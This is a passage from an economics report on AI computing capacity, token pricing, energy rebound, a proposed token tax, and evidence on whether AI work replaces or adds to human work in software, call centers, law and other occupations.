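According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may only reflect a transition between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but hadn't recorded any sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

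Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The estimate uses its new index of inference performance, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. A forecaster who looks only at raw computing power would underestimate how many more agents the new chips can run.

Even so, Epoch AI says that demand for AI chips exceeds supply. It adds that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so building much faster would take "dramatic economic changes." Not all of this capacity is used for AI labor for customers. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and companies also use AI chips for tasks such as choosing which advertisements to show.

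Scarcity has pushed up the price of renting AI chips. Tunguz reports that rental prices at specialized cloud companies rose 48 percent in a year, and that one of them, CoreWeave, charged 30 to 50 percent more when customers renewed their leases. The underlying data cover Nvidia's Hopper and Ampere chips, older models that would normally get cheaper with age.

Tokens can get cheaper while chips get more expensive, because sellers get more tokens out of each chip. Ramp's customers paid 58 percent less per token on average over about the same period. With chip rents up 48 percent, a seller would have needed roughly 3.5 times as many tokens from each hour of chip time to keep its margin. Tunguz lists ways to do this, including shrinking models, reusing earlier answers and sending easy questions to smaller models. Part of the fall in the average price came from customers choosing cheaper models,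 so the gain in tokens per hour for any one model was probably smaller.

### What full data centers show

AI companies seem to fill new data center capacity soon after it opens, much as traffic on American urban interstates grew about in proportion to their capacity. Congestion on a free road delays drivers. A shortage of chips also slows service, but cloud companies can raise rents, limit how much each customer uses or put customers on waiting lists as well.

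Zhang and Zhang's model includes this effect. Sellers add a scarcity charge proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. The charge rises fivefold when use goes from 50 to 90 percent of capacity.

Chip rents, unlike traffic counts, can help show whether lower prices increased use. If new chips fill up only after rents fall, the lower price may have attracted the extra use. If they fill up while rents rise, demand must have grown for some other reason, such as better models or more efficient use of each chip. Over the past year, new chips have filled up while rents have risen.

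While every chip is busy, a more efficient model can't change the total computing power in use. If models need half the computation per token, the same chips can produce twice as many tokens, and sellers have to lower the price until customers buy them all. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.6, the price has to fall by about 69 percent, and revenue per chip falls by 37 percent. If it is 1.5, the price has to fall by only 37 percent, and revenue per chip rises by 26 percent. Efficiency affects computing power later, by changing how many new chips companies find worth buying.

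Rising chip rents are consistent with elastic demand, since efficiency gains would then make each chip more valuable. They are equally consistent with inelastic demand if enough new customers arrived over the same year. Full data centers don't settle the question either, but together with the rents they show that recent efficiency gains haven't left companies with idle chips.

### Electricity

Electricity use depends on a fourth quantity, the energy each computation takes, which usually falls with each new generation of chips. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that the world's data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).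 Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026), so the projection implies growth of about 16 percent a year.

That is much slower than the growth in chip sales, partly because newer chips do more computing per kilowatt-hour and partly because data centers also run ordinary websites and business software, which make up much of the total. AI's share is growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the power capacity of all AI data centers was about equal to New York State's peak use.

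The agency's projection reflects what companies can build as well as what customers want. Delays in grid connections hold back growth, as do shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins chips and memory into a working unit). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and companies won't build all of them. If demand for AI turned out to be twice as elastic as the agency expects, much of the extra demand would probably raise rents before it raised electricity use.

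*Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that running models accounted for 60 to 70 percent of AI's electricity use in 2024, with training taking most of the rest. The price of tokens affects training only indirectly, since labs decide how much training to do based on their budgets and their hopes for the next model. At the paper's figure of 0.0005 watt-hours per token, the 3.2 quadrillion tokens Google processed in May 2026 would take 1.6 terawatt-hours. Over a year, that would come to about 19 terawatt-hours, or 4 percent of the electricity all data centers used in 2025. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because energy per token varies greatly between models.

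### How much rebound to assume

Some energy forecasts multiply current AI use by a lower figure for energy use per token. This assumes that AI use won't grow, whether because of lower prices or for other reasons. If models need half the computation per token and the price falls to match, the method predicts a 50 percent saving. But if the price elasticity of demand is 0.6, the saving is only 24 percent, because greater use cancels 52 percent of the predicted saving (the rebound).

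*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that companies would probably use efficiency gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments, even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times. *Photons = Tokens* goes further and assumes that every tenfold fall in cost enlarges the market more than tenfold, which requires an elasticity of demand above one at every price.

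With efficiency gains that large, a small difference in elasticity can greatly change total energy use. Suppose efficiency improves 10,000-fold and the price falls by the same factor. Total energy use then falls by 60 percent if the elasticity is 0.9, but rises 2.5-fold if it is 1.1. The OpenRouter estimate for individual sellers, 1.11, is too imprecise to show whether extra demand will offset some or all of the efficiency gain, and demand across the whole market is probably less elastic in the short run. The elasticity may also fall below one as AI gets cheaper, as it did for artificial light.

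For the next few years, assuming no rebound is a worse mistake than assuming total rebound. Efficiency has improved severalfold a year, yet companies have kept adding chips and paying more to rent them. This growth doesn't prove that rebound is total, because much of it came from better models and new customers. Because chips and grid connections are in short supply, forecasts for 2030 should depend more on how fast companies can build than on any estimate of elasticity, though elasticity matters more over longer periods.

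### Charging for use

Many transport economists favor charging for road use to reduce congestion. On a badly congested road where 1 percent more traffic raises travel time by 4 percent, each extra driver delays the others by a total of about four times the driver's own travel time. A charge equal to the value of that delay discourages trips that are worth less than the delay they cause. In European cities with tolls, traffic grew much less after highway expansions than elsewhere.

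The closest AI counterpart is a token tax, a charge on the tokens customers use. The case for it is different, because AI customers already pay for the chips they use, and chip rental prices already rise when chips are scarce. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want the tax to replace revenue that governments could lose if AI takes over paid work. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar spent on tokens. The money would go to the customer's country, even if the data center is abroad. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens AI companies report. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to do this yet, and that companies could avoid the tax by running open models on their own hardware.

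The proposed tax would apply only to final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. But much of the AI labor that replaces workers is an input that companies buy to produce something else, so the exemption could leave out a large part of what the tax is meant to cover.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation. They argue that if a model comes to need half the computation for the same 1,000 tokens, a tax on computation would raise half as much revenue, even though the AI replaces just as much human work. A fixed charge per token would avoid this drop, but the percentage tax they describe would also raise less if the seller passed its savings on to customers. The tax on computation has an advantage for reducing electricity use, because it rewards companies for making their models more efficient.

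Irwin and colleagues consider the objection that a token tax would suppress the new demand that makes cheap AI valuable, because artificially high prices could stop AI from spreading through the economy and raising productivity. They reply that governments could wait until AI is causing transformative growth and tax only firms with profits above a threshold. Even if the tax did hold back demand, they think unemployment, stagnant wages and inequality would be worse than higher prices.

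The reply to this objection depends on how much use the tax would prevent. If sellers pass all of a 10 percent tax on to buyers, token use falls by about 6 percent at a price elasticity of 0.6 and 13 percent at 1.5. The objection is therefore strongest when demand is elastic, which is also when cheaper AI creates the most new work.

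## How much of AI's work replaces people's work, and how much is new?

In August 2025 Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers and researchers about their work with Claude, its AI model. On average, they estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it (Anthropic, 2025). They mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests, exploratory experiments and small code fixes that nobody used to have time to make.

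Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* words the question well by asking about work that "no one would have done", so a task that a colleague would have picked up counts as replaced. But respondents chose among five broad ranges, the lowest of which was 0 to 20 percent. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, someone whose true answer was zero counted as 10 percent, and the real average could be anywhere from 17 to 37 percent. Respondents also gave their names, and the people most interested in Claude were probably the most likely to reply. Respondents couldn't know whom Anthropic would have hired to write tests and documentation without AI, so the survey may count some replaced jobs as new work.

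The engineers' other answers suggest that some of the extra output is work done sooner. They said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and got 50 percent more done, which means a third of their current output is extra. But tasks they would not otherwise have done made up only 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work, or about 16 percent of all their work. The rest of the extra output may be tasks they would have reached eventually. These are rough self-reports, but the distinction matters for forecasts because clearing a backlog faster raises output only until the backlog runs out.

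Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports national survey results for employed Americans who use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Of these workers, 27 percent said AI had replaced some of their tasks, and 21 percent said they had started new ones because of it. About 11 percent reported both changes and more than 60 percent reported neither, so most of them apparently use AI to help with tasks they still do. These percentages are shares of workers, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's share of work.

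In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20 percent of workers said AI now does most or all of a task that their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. That is clearly diverted demand, though the survey didn't measure how many hours of work those coworkers and contractors lost.

Questions about time savings can hide new work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports how many more hours people would have needed to finish their work without AI. The most common answer, from 31 percent, was one to two hours. But some of that work might not have been done without AI. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand may report ten hours saved, even if nobody would have built it by hand. Converting such answers into lost jobs would count new work as displaced labor.

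### More code than software

Software developers leave unusually detailed records of their work on GitHub, a website where they store and share code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 of them as they adopted AI tools. It matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used the tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

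| Stage of production | Output, as a multiple of its old level | Share of output that is extra |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 94% |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 74% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 64% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for shared code) | 2.5 | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 33% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 | 23% |

Nearly all of the work counted as new when measured by lines of code, but less than a quarter did when measured by releases.

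Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. In simplified form, with every quantity as a multiple of its old level,

output = [0.75 × (previous stage's output)^(−3) + 0.25 × (human effort)^(−3)]^(−1/3).

The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work of checking and combining it. If human effort stays the same, a stage's output can grow by at most 59 percent, however much code reaches it. The gain shrinks at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases. Autocomplete raised lines of code 3.3-fold, which in the model raises releases by about 9 percent. An unlimited supply of code would raise them by only 9.5 percent.

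The observed increase in releases from autocomplete was 10 percent, but the researchers had chosen the model's parameters to fit the autocomplete data. Newer tools have already passed the ceiling. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20 percent on their own, probably because they also help with the later stages. Human effort therefore limits output less as AI takes over more of the checking.

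A broader estimate puts the share of new code much lower. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes about 29 percent of functions in the programming language Python in the United States and has raised developers' output by 3.6 percent. If both figures applied to the same code, only about 12 percent of the AI-written functions would be additional, and the rest would replace functions people used to write. This split is rough because the 3.6 percent figure covers all online code contributions, not only Python functions. The study appeared in January 2026, so it provides little evidence about the newest agents.

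### Who checks the extra work?

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Over ten months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised that number 1.46-fold and company-wide trends account for the rest of the increase. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

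The target gave people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request got larger. Pull requests that added features roughly doubled in size, and bug fixes grew even faster. He and colleagues take this as evidence that people weren't gaming the target, though they didn't measure what the extra code was worth.

On the main estimate, AI accounted for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests. The company spent $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, or roughly $60 for each extra pull request. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, a pull request used to cost about $700. The $60 doesn't include other AI tools or the time people spend on review.

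Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the company coped mainly by having AI review more of them. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. But the company's total number of pull requests had tripled, so AI still created more reviewing work for people, who reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before, though more superficially.

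The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but the rate reflects only faults that somebody noticed. A company can get past the limit of human review by checking less, and the resulting faults may take longer than ten months to appear.

### Apps without users

Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. If people wanted the additional apps, total use of new apps should have risen too. Demirer and colleagues counted the ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months and found no increase in the total. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, even though the number of new apps had recovered from a long decline. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled, while downloads continued to fall.

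The share of new apps with almost no users also rose. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need longer than three months to find the good ones. They cite a similar finding for books, in which Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon while average quality fell.

App stores don't include software that companies build for themselves, which is most of what Anthropic's engineers described. A dashboard for a team of six may be worth building even though it has few users. But before AI, people didn't build such tools because they were worth less than a developer would have cost. New work of this kind is therefore usually worth less per task than the work AI replaces.

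Some of AI's work also replaces products from other companies. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32 percent of respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build the functions with coding agents. The software is new to the organization that builds it, but a vendor loses a sale. This effect doesn't yet show in national figures. Ready-made software rose from 46 to 50 percent of American software investment between 2022 and 2025, while the share that firms built themselves fell slightly. But these figures value in-house software by developers' pay, so they wouldn't rise if a team built twice as much at the same cost.

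### What happened to developers' jobs?

American software publishers employed about 653,000 people in August 2026, 1.7 percent below their peak in November 2022. The index of developer job advertisements that Malo and colleagues use fell much further, from 234 in February 2022 to 78 in October 2026.

About 60 percent of that fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI can't have caused that part. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Interest rates then rose sharply, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. Advertisements have risen by 16 percent since January 2025, the period in which coding agents spread. AI therefore doesn't explain the whole decline, though the recent rise doesn't show that agents create jobs.

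The company that He and colleagues studied had roughly 50% more people contributing code at the end of the study period than at the start, judging by the growth in total and individual output. It was expanding and unusually keen on AI, so other firms may differ.

Freelancers seem to be losing more work. Fiverr, a website where customers buy small, self-contained jobs, had 22 percent fewer active buyers than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue fell by 15.5 percent. Its managers partly blame AI. The volume of work on Upwork, a similar site, fell by only 3.6 percent. Both sites sell much more than programming. AI can often do a small job from start to finish, in which case extra demand creates no work for people.

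### Call centers

A call handled by a person costs a company roughly $2 to $10, so replacing people with AI can save a lot of money. Worldwide call center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not done so in any quarter since at least 2009. Revelio Labs says call centers had long been a dependable route into formal office work in middle- and lower-income countries.

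Offshoring can't explain this decline, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila leaves the world total unchanged, but it can distort national figures. *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (이, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs finding that job growth has slowed since late 2022 in industries exposed to AI, including call centers, and most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States. Some of that work may have gone to countries with cheaper labor. The slowdown also began before most firms could have put ChatGPT to use, when rising interest rates were discouraging hiring in general.

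Outsourcing is still growing in the Philippines. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the industry at 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue in 2025. Call centers could still be declining worldwide, because the Philippines may be gaining work from other countries and its outsourcing industry also includes IT and back-office services.

AI may be helping work move abroad. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI could make labor easier to trade in the same way, by reducing language barriers. If an American company moves its support line to Manila for this reason, Filipino workers gain jobs, but customers get no more service than before.

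AI assistance also raised support agents' productivity by 14 percent, according to Fortune. At that rate, the same calls would take 12 percent fewer hours. Employment has fallen by less than half as much, either because companies are answering more calls or because many haven't adopted the tools. Revelio Labs counts workers, not calls, so its data can't show which explanation is right. Large growth in calls seems unlikely, because people usually call when something has gone wrong, and lower call center costs don't make that happen more often.

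### Legal need and legal budgets

Law has much more unmet need. In *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, an essay in the *New York University Law Review*'s online edition, Chang (2026) predicts that AI will increase the total amount of legal work. Low-income Americans get too little help or none with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. Organizations funded by the Legal Services Corporation, which supports legal aid, receive nearly two million requests a year and turn away 49 percent of them.

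Chang expects extra legal work to arise in four ways. Lower prices bring in clients who couldn't afford a lawyer, and problems that people used to leave alone become worth pursuing. Courts and clients come to expect more thorough work. Lawyers also take on new tasks, such as checking what AI has written.

But Chang acknowledges that a poor family that needs a lawyer may be no more able to pay $25 an hour than $250, and expects legal aid groups to serve these clients from their fixed budgets. In the essay's example, AI cuts the labor cost of defending a tenant by 80 percent, so a clinic can represent five tenants for the labor cost of defending one before.

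That would be a great gain for tenants, but it creates no extra work for lawyers, because five cases that each take a fifth of the labor need the same total hours as one case did before. If the AI costs anything, clinics would have to pay for it with some of the money for lawyers. If the clinics took on only the people they now turn away, their cases would roughly double and their lawyers' hours would fall by about 60 percent. Legal employment would grow through this route only if legal aid received more money.

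Chang's historical evidence has a similar problem. Chang says that cash machines reduced the number of tellers in a typical bank branch from 20 to 13 while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, and presents this as a case in which employment grew. But on these figures, urban branches employed 7 percent fewer tellers (13 ÷ 20 × 1.43 = 0.93). Chang also cites growth in teller jobs between 1999 and 2009, which is mostly a different period from the one the branch figures cover.

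Recent hiring doesn't settle the matter either. Of the Americans who graduated from law school in 2024, 93.4 percent had a job within ten months, the highest rate on record. Chang argues that if AI threatened lawyers' jobs, this figure would already have fallen. But only 30 percent of lawyers in a 2024 survey used AI, and many of the graduates had probably accepted their jobs well before AI could affect hiring.

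Higher standards could create work without much benefit to clients. Chang notes that legal documents got longer after word processors arrived. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file longer arguments, each has to pay somebody to read the other's. Lawyers would have more work, but neither client would be more likely to win.

Restrictions on who may give legal advice also protect lawyers' work. Several American states are considering looser rules. If AI could advise tenants directly, it might meet far more of the unmet need while creating hardly any work for lawyers.

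### Translators and accountants

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* reviews experiments in other professions. The center generally favors light regulation, but independent researchers ran the experiments. In one, by Ali Merali, 300 professional translators used AI models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time per task by 12.3 percent, improved quality and raised earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much as more skilled ones.

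Most of the rise in earnings comes from faster work. Finishing a task in 12.3 percent less time raises earnings per minute by 14 percent if the payment stays the same. In an open market, clients who know that a translation takes less time can offer less for it, so the rise doesn't mean that AI will raise translators' pay. The translators were also given their work in the experiment, so it couldn't show whether clients would order more translations or use AI without a translator.

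Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie found that accountants who used AI supported 18 percent more clients a week, closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and recorded more detail. Clients therefore also benefited from faster and better accounts, which the number of clients doesn't measure. The extra clients may have come from other accountants, so total accounting work could have grown by much less than 18 percent.

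### Why the results differ

The table compares the occupations. A dash means that none of these studies measured the result.

| Occupation | Saving in cost or time | Output | Use by customers | Jobs or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About $60 in AI charges per extra pull request at one company | Commits up 180%, releases up 30% | No rise for new apps | Publishers' employment 1.7% below its 2022 peak |
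| Call centers | 12% fewer hours per call with AI assistance | – | – | 5.3% fewer workers worldwide than at the peak |
| Law | 33–57% less time per task, in a trial with students | – | – | Record employment among 2024 graduates |
| Translation | 12% less time per tenfold increase in training computation | – | – | 16% more per minute, in an experiment |
| Accounting | Books closed 7.5 days sooner | 18% more clients per accountant | – | – |

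Only software has figures in every column, and the growth they show gets smaller at each step from code to customers. In the other occupations, researchers know that AI saves time but not whether people buy more of the service. We can't learn this from the employment figures, because they also reflect interest rates, earlier hiring and work moving between countries.

Law is a better candidate for growth than call centers partly because it has more unmet need. But meeting that need creates jobs only if people still do part of each extra task, as lawyers do when they appear in court.

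It also matters whether the person who orders the work pays for it. The developers whom He and colleagues studied had no limit on their AI use, so an extra pull request took their time but not their money. Their employer's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Some of the new work probably exists only because the tools were free to the people using them. A company that set a budget would find out how much of that work its managers wanted.

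## How do forecasts of job losses change when new demand is counted?

Many forecasts of job losses start from job exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do. Researchers list each occupation's tasks, judge which ones AI could do, and multiply the exposed share by the number of workers. If AI could do half the tasks in an occupation with a million workers, this method counts 500,000 jobs as at risk.

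Treating that number as a forecast requires several more assumptions. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as separate stages, and an exposure score measures only the first. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that most exposure scores are fixed for each occupation, although employers may rewrite jobs as AI spreads. The calculation also depends on the usually unstated assumption that customers will buy exactly as much as before.

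About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply. Radiologists also check patients' histories, decide how urgent a case is and sign reports, so AI took over some of their tasks but not the whole job. Demand for scans has grown too, but partly because the population is aging, so the shortage is poor evidence that cheaper scans created work.

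### Correcting a fixed-output forecast

The tax-return example from the opening section shows how much assuming fixed output matters. Labor is 60 percent of the cost of a return, and AI takes over some of the hours at a tenth of the human price. The table shows the change in total human hours.

| Share of hours AI does | Output fixed | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
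| 10% | −10% | −7.5% | −4.9% | +0.6% |
| 50% | −50% | −41.5% | −31.5% | −6.2% |
| 90% | −90% | −86.1% | −80.5% | −62.1% |

When AI does a tenth of the work, counting new demand can turn a predicted loss of human hours into a slight gain. When it does nine tenths, the elasticity of demand would have to be about 3.5 to restore all the lost hours. Since the elasticity is unknown for most services, a forecaster who assumes AI will do half the hours should give a range of losses instead of a single figure of 50 percent.

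Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. If he means that AI will do half of the work done today, and entry-level work resembles the example, 6 to 42 percent of those jobs would be lost at these elasticities. If he means that half of the jobs will be gone after demand has responded, AI would have to do about 68 percent of the hours at an elasticity of 1.

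Fofanah's simulated labor market also shows the effect of holding output fixed. When firms couldn't change their number of positions, AI raised unemployment by 23.7 percentage points, because each job it took left one fewer for people. When firms could expand, the increase was 4.1 points at an elasticity of 2 for each firm's product. The parameters are invented, so real forecasts of job losses may shrink much less.

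### Jobs in other trades

A forecast can also include jobs in other trades. Suppose customers used to spend $100 on tax returns, of which $60 went to wages, and wages are also 60 percent of the cost of everything else they buy. AI then replaces half of the hours people work on each return, and customers' total spending stays the same.

| Elasticity | Wages in tax returns | Spending on other things | Wages from other things | All wages |
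|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −$25 | +$15 | +$9 | −$16 |
| 1 | −$19 | $0 | $0 | −$19 |
| 2 | −$4 | −$37 | −$22 | −$26 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, customers have $15 left over, and spending it elsewhere replaces about a third of the wages that tax preparers lose. At an elasticity of 2, the preparers keep nearly all their wages, but customers spend an extra $37 on returns and cut back on other things. Total wages fall the most in this case, because money moves from services in which labor is 60 percent of the cost to one in which it is now only 41 percent.

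Actual losses would probably be smaller, because some of what tax firms spend on rent and equipment pays other workers, and higher productivity can increase total spending. But strong demand for the automated service doesn't necessarily help workers as a whole.

Economists usually analyze these effects with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarizes. In this model, machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect). Production gets cheaper and output grows, which raises demand for the work people still do (the productivity effect). People also take up tasks that didn't exist before (the reinstatement effect).

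Total pay equals output times labor's share of it. If automation cuts labor's share from 60 to 50 percent, output has to grow by 20 percent to keep total pay the same. If new tasks then raise the share to 55 percent, growth of 9 percent is enough.

Over the long run, new tasks have created many jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites research by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who traced new job titles over eight decades and found that most Americans now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. This is good evidence that economies generate new kinds of work, but it doesn't show that new jobs arrive in time for the people who lost the old ones.

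Industrial robots are a less encouraging case, because any new demand and new tasks they brought didn't make up for the jobs and wages lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labor markets and estimated that adding one robot per thousand workers lowers the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). If 60 percent of the population works, that is about 3.3 fewer jobs per robot.

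### When AI becomes a closer substitute

Most of these calculations treat AI's abilities as fixed. Narayanan and Pace instead model customers who choose between human work and AI work while AI gets both cheaper and better. AI's share of their spending is

r = αp^(1−σ) ÷ [(1 − α) + αp^(1−σ)].

Here p is the price of AI work as a fraction of the human price, α (alpha) is the share of spending AI would get if both cost the same, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work. The table shows AI's share of spending when α is 10 percent.

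| Elasticity of substitution | AI at a tenth of the human price | AI at a hundredth of the human price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 92% |
| 3 | 92% | 99.9% |

Making AI cheaper increases its share of customers' spending only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work, is above one. When σ is below one, customers need both kinds of work, so AI's share falls as it gets cheaper. A low price therefore can't push people out of the market unless AI is also good enough to stand in for them.

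Narayanan and Pace assume that σ rises steadily as computing power grows exponentially. With the rough inputs they suggest, σ would take 20 years to reach one. But those inputs count only improvements in algorithms. Adding the 2.6-fold annual growth in raw computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates would shorten this to about 10 years. If progress slowed so that σ grew with the square root of time, reaching one would take about 100 years instead of 10.

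The timing is therefore little more than a guess. Narayanan and Pace base the link between computing power and σ on how fast AI models' prediction errors fall in training, which may have little to do with how well AI replaces an accountant. Their model also estimates shares of spending rather than numbers of jobs. If AI's share rises from 10 to 53 percent, spending on human work falls by 47 percent when the market stays the same size but rises by 5 percent when it doubles.

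### Who does the new tasks?

New demand offsets job losses only to the extent that people, rather than AI, do the new work. Suppose automation eliminates 500,000 jobs and AI does 80 percent of the hours in new tasks. Replacing the lost jobs would then require new work equivalent to 2.5 million jobs.

Anton Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) considers an extreme case. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any cognitive work people can do, and that robots will soon do all physical work as well. Human workers and machines are then perfect substitutes, so an employer won't pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. If the machine costs $20,000 a year, that is the most the person can earn, and the limit drops as machines get cheaper. New demand increases the amount of work firms want done, but they can meet it by adding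 machines.

Wages could rise for a long time before that point. Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power they take and assumes that AI can do more of them over time. According to the abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024), wages depend on a race between automation and investment in capital. If automation is slow enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever.

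*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which growth can continue without. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labor's share of GDP approaches zero. But people may keep some supplementary work, because computing power has more valuable uses. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason.

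Labor's share of GDP can become tiny without pay falling. If total wages stayed at $15 trillion while GDP grew from $30 trillion to $300 trillion, labor's share would fall from 50 to 5 percent without anyone having to earn less. Workers would still lose bargaining power. In a passage quoted by Faster, Please!, Restrepo writes that "today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," but in an economy with AGI hardly anyone would notice.

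These results require a great deal of computing power. The world's AI chips could do about 10^22 calculations a second in 2025, according to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025). If reproducing one person's office work took 10^15 calculations a second, a figure chosen only for illustration, those chips could replace 10 million people. If total computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, it could replace the entire American workforce of roughly 170 million after about three years. If a physical job took a thousand times as much computing power as an office job, the chips of 2025 could replace only 10,000 people.

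People find it easy to move around and handle objects, but these tasks can be much harder for machines than mathematics. If essential physical tasks stay expensive enough to automate, people can keep doing them for a long time, and labor keeps a share of income. There would still be jobs for electricians and nurses, but office workers would have to retrain for that work and compete with the people already doing it.

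Other economists doubt that AI will take over whole jobs even in offices. Autor has argued since 2015 that automating some activities can raise demand for the ones people still do. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu make a related argument in their book *Messy Jobs*, quoted in Chicago Booth Review, that most jobs are bundles of tasks that somebody has to do together. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), asks what will still be scarce when AI is plentiful. One possible answer is human company, because a better AI model isn't a substitute if people want their teacher or musician to be human.

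In a workplace study that Erik Brynjolfsson co-wrote, an AI assistant helped less experienced and less skilled workers the most. This could open new tasks to more people, but that would help employment only if demand grew enough.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Slow institutions give people more time to move into new work, but that work will exist only if some tasks stay human because machines remain expensive, the law requires a person or customers want one. If none do, Korinek's conclusion is hard to avoid.

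### 1.5 million missing jobs

The American economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came from employers not hiring workers rather than laying them off.

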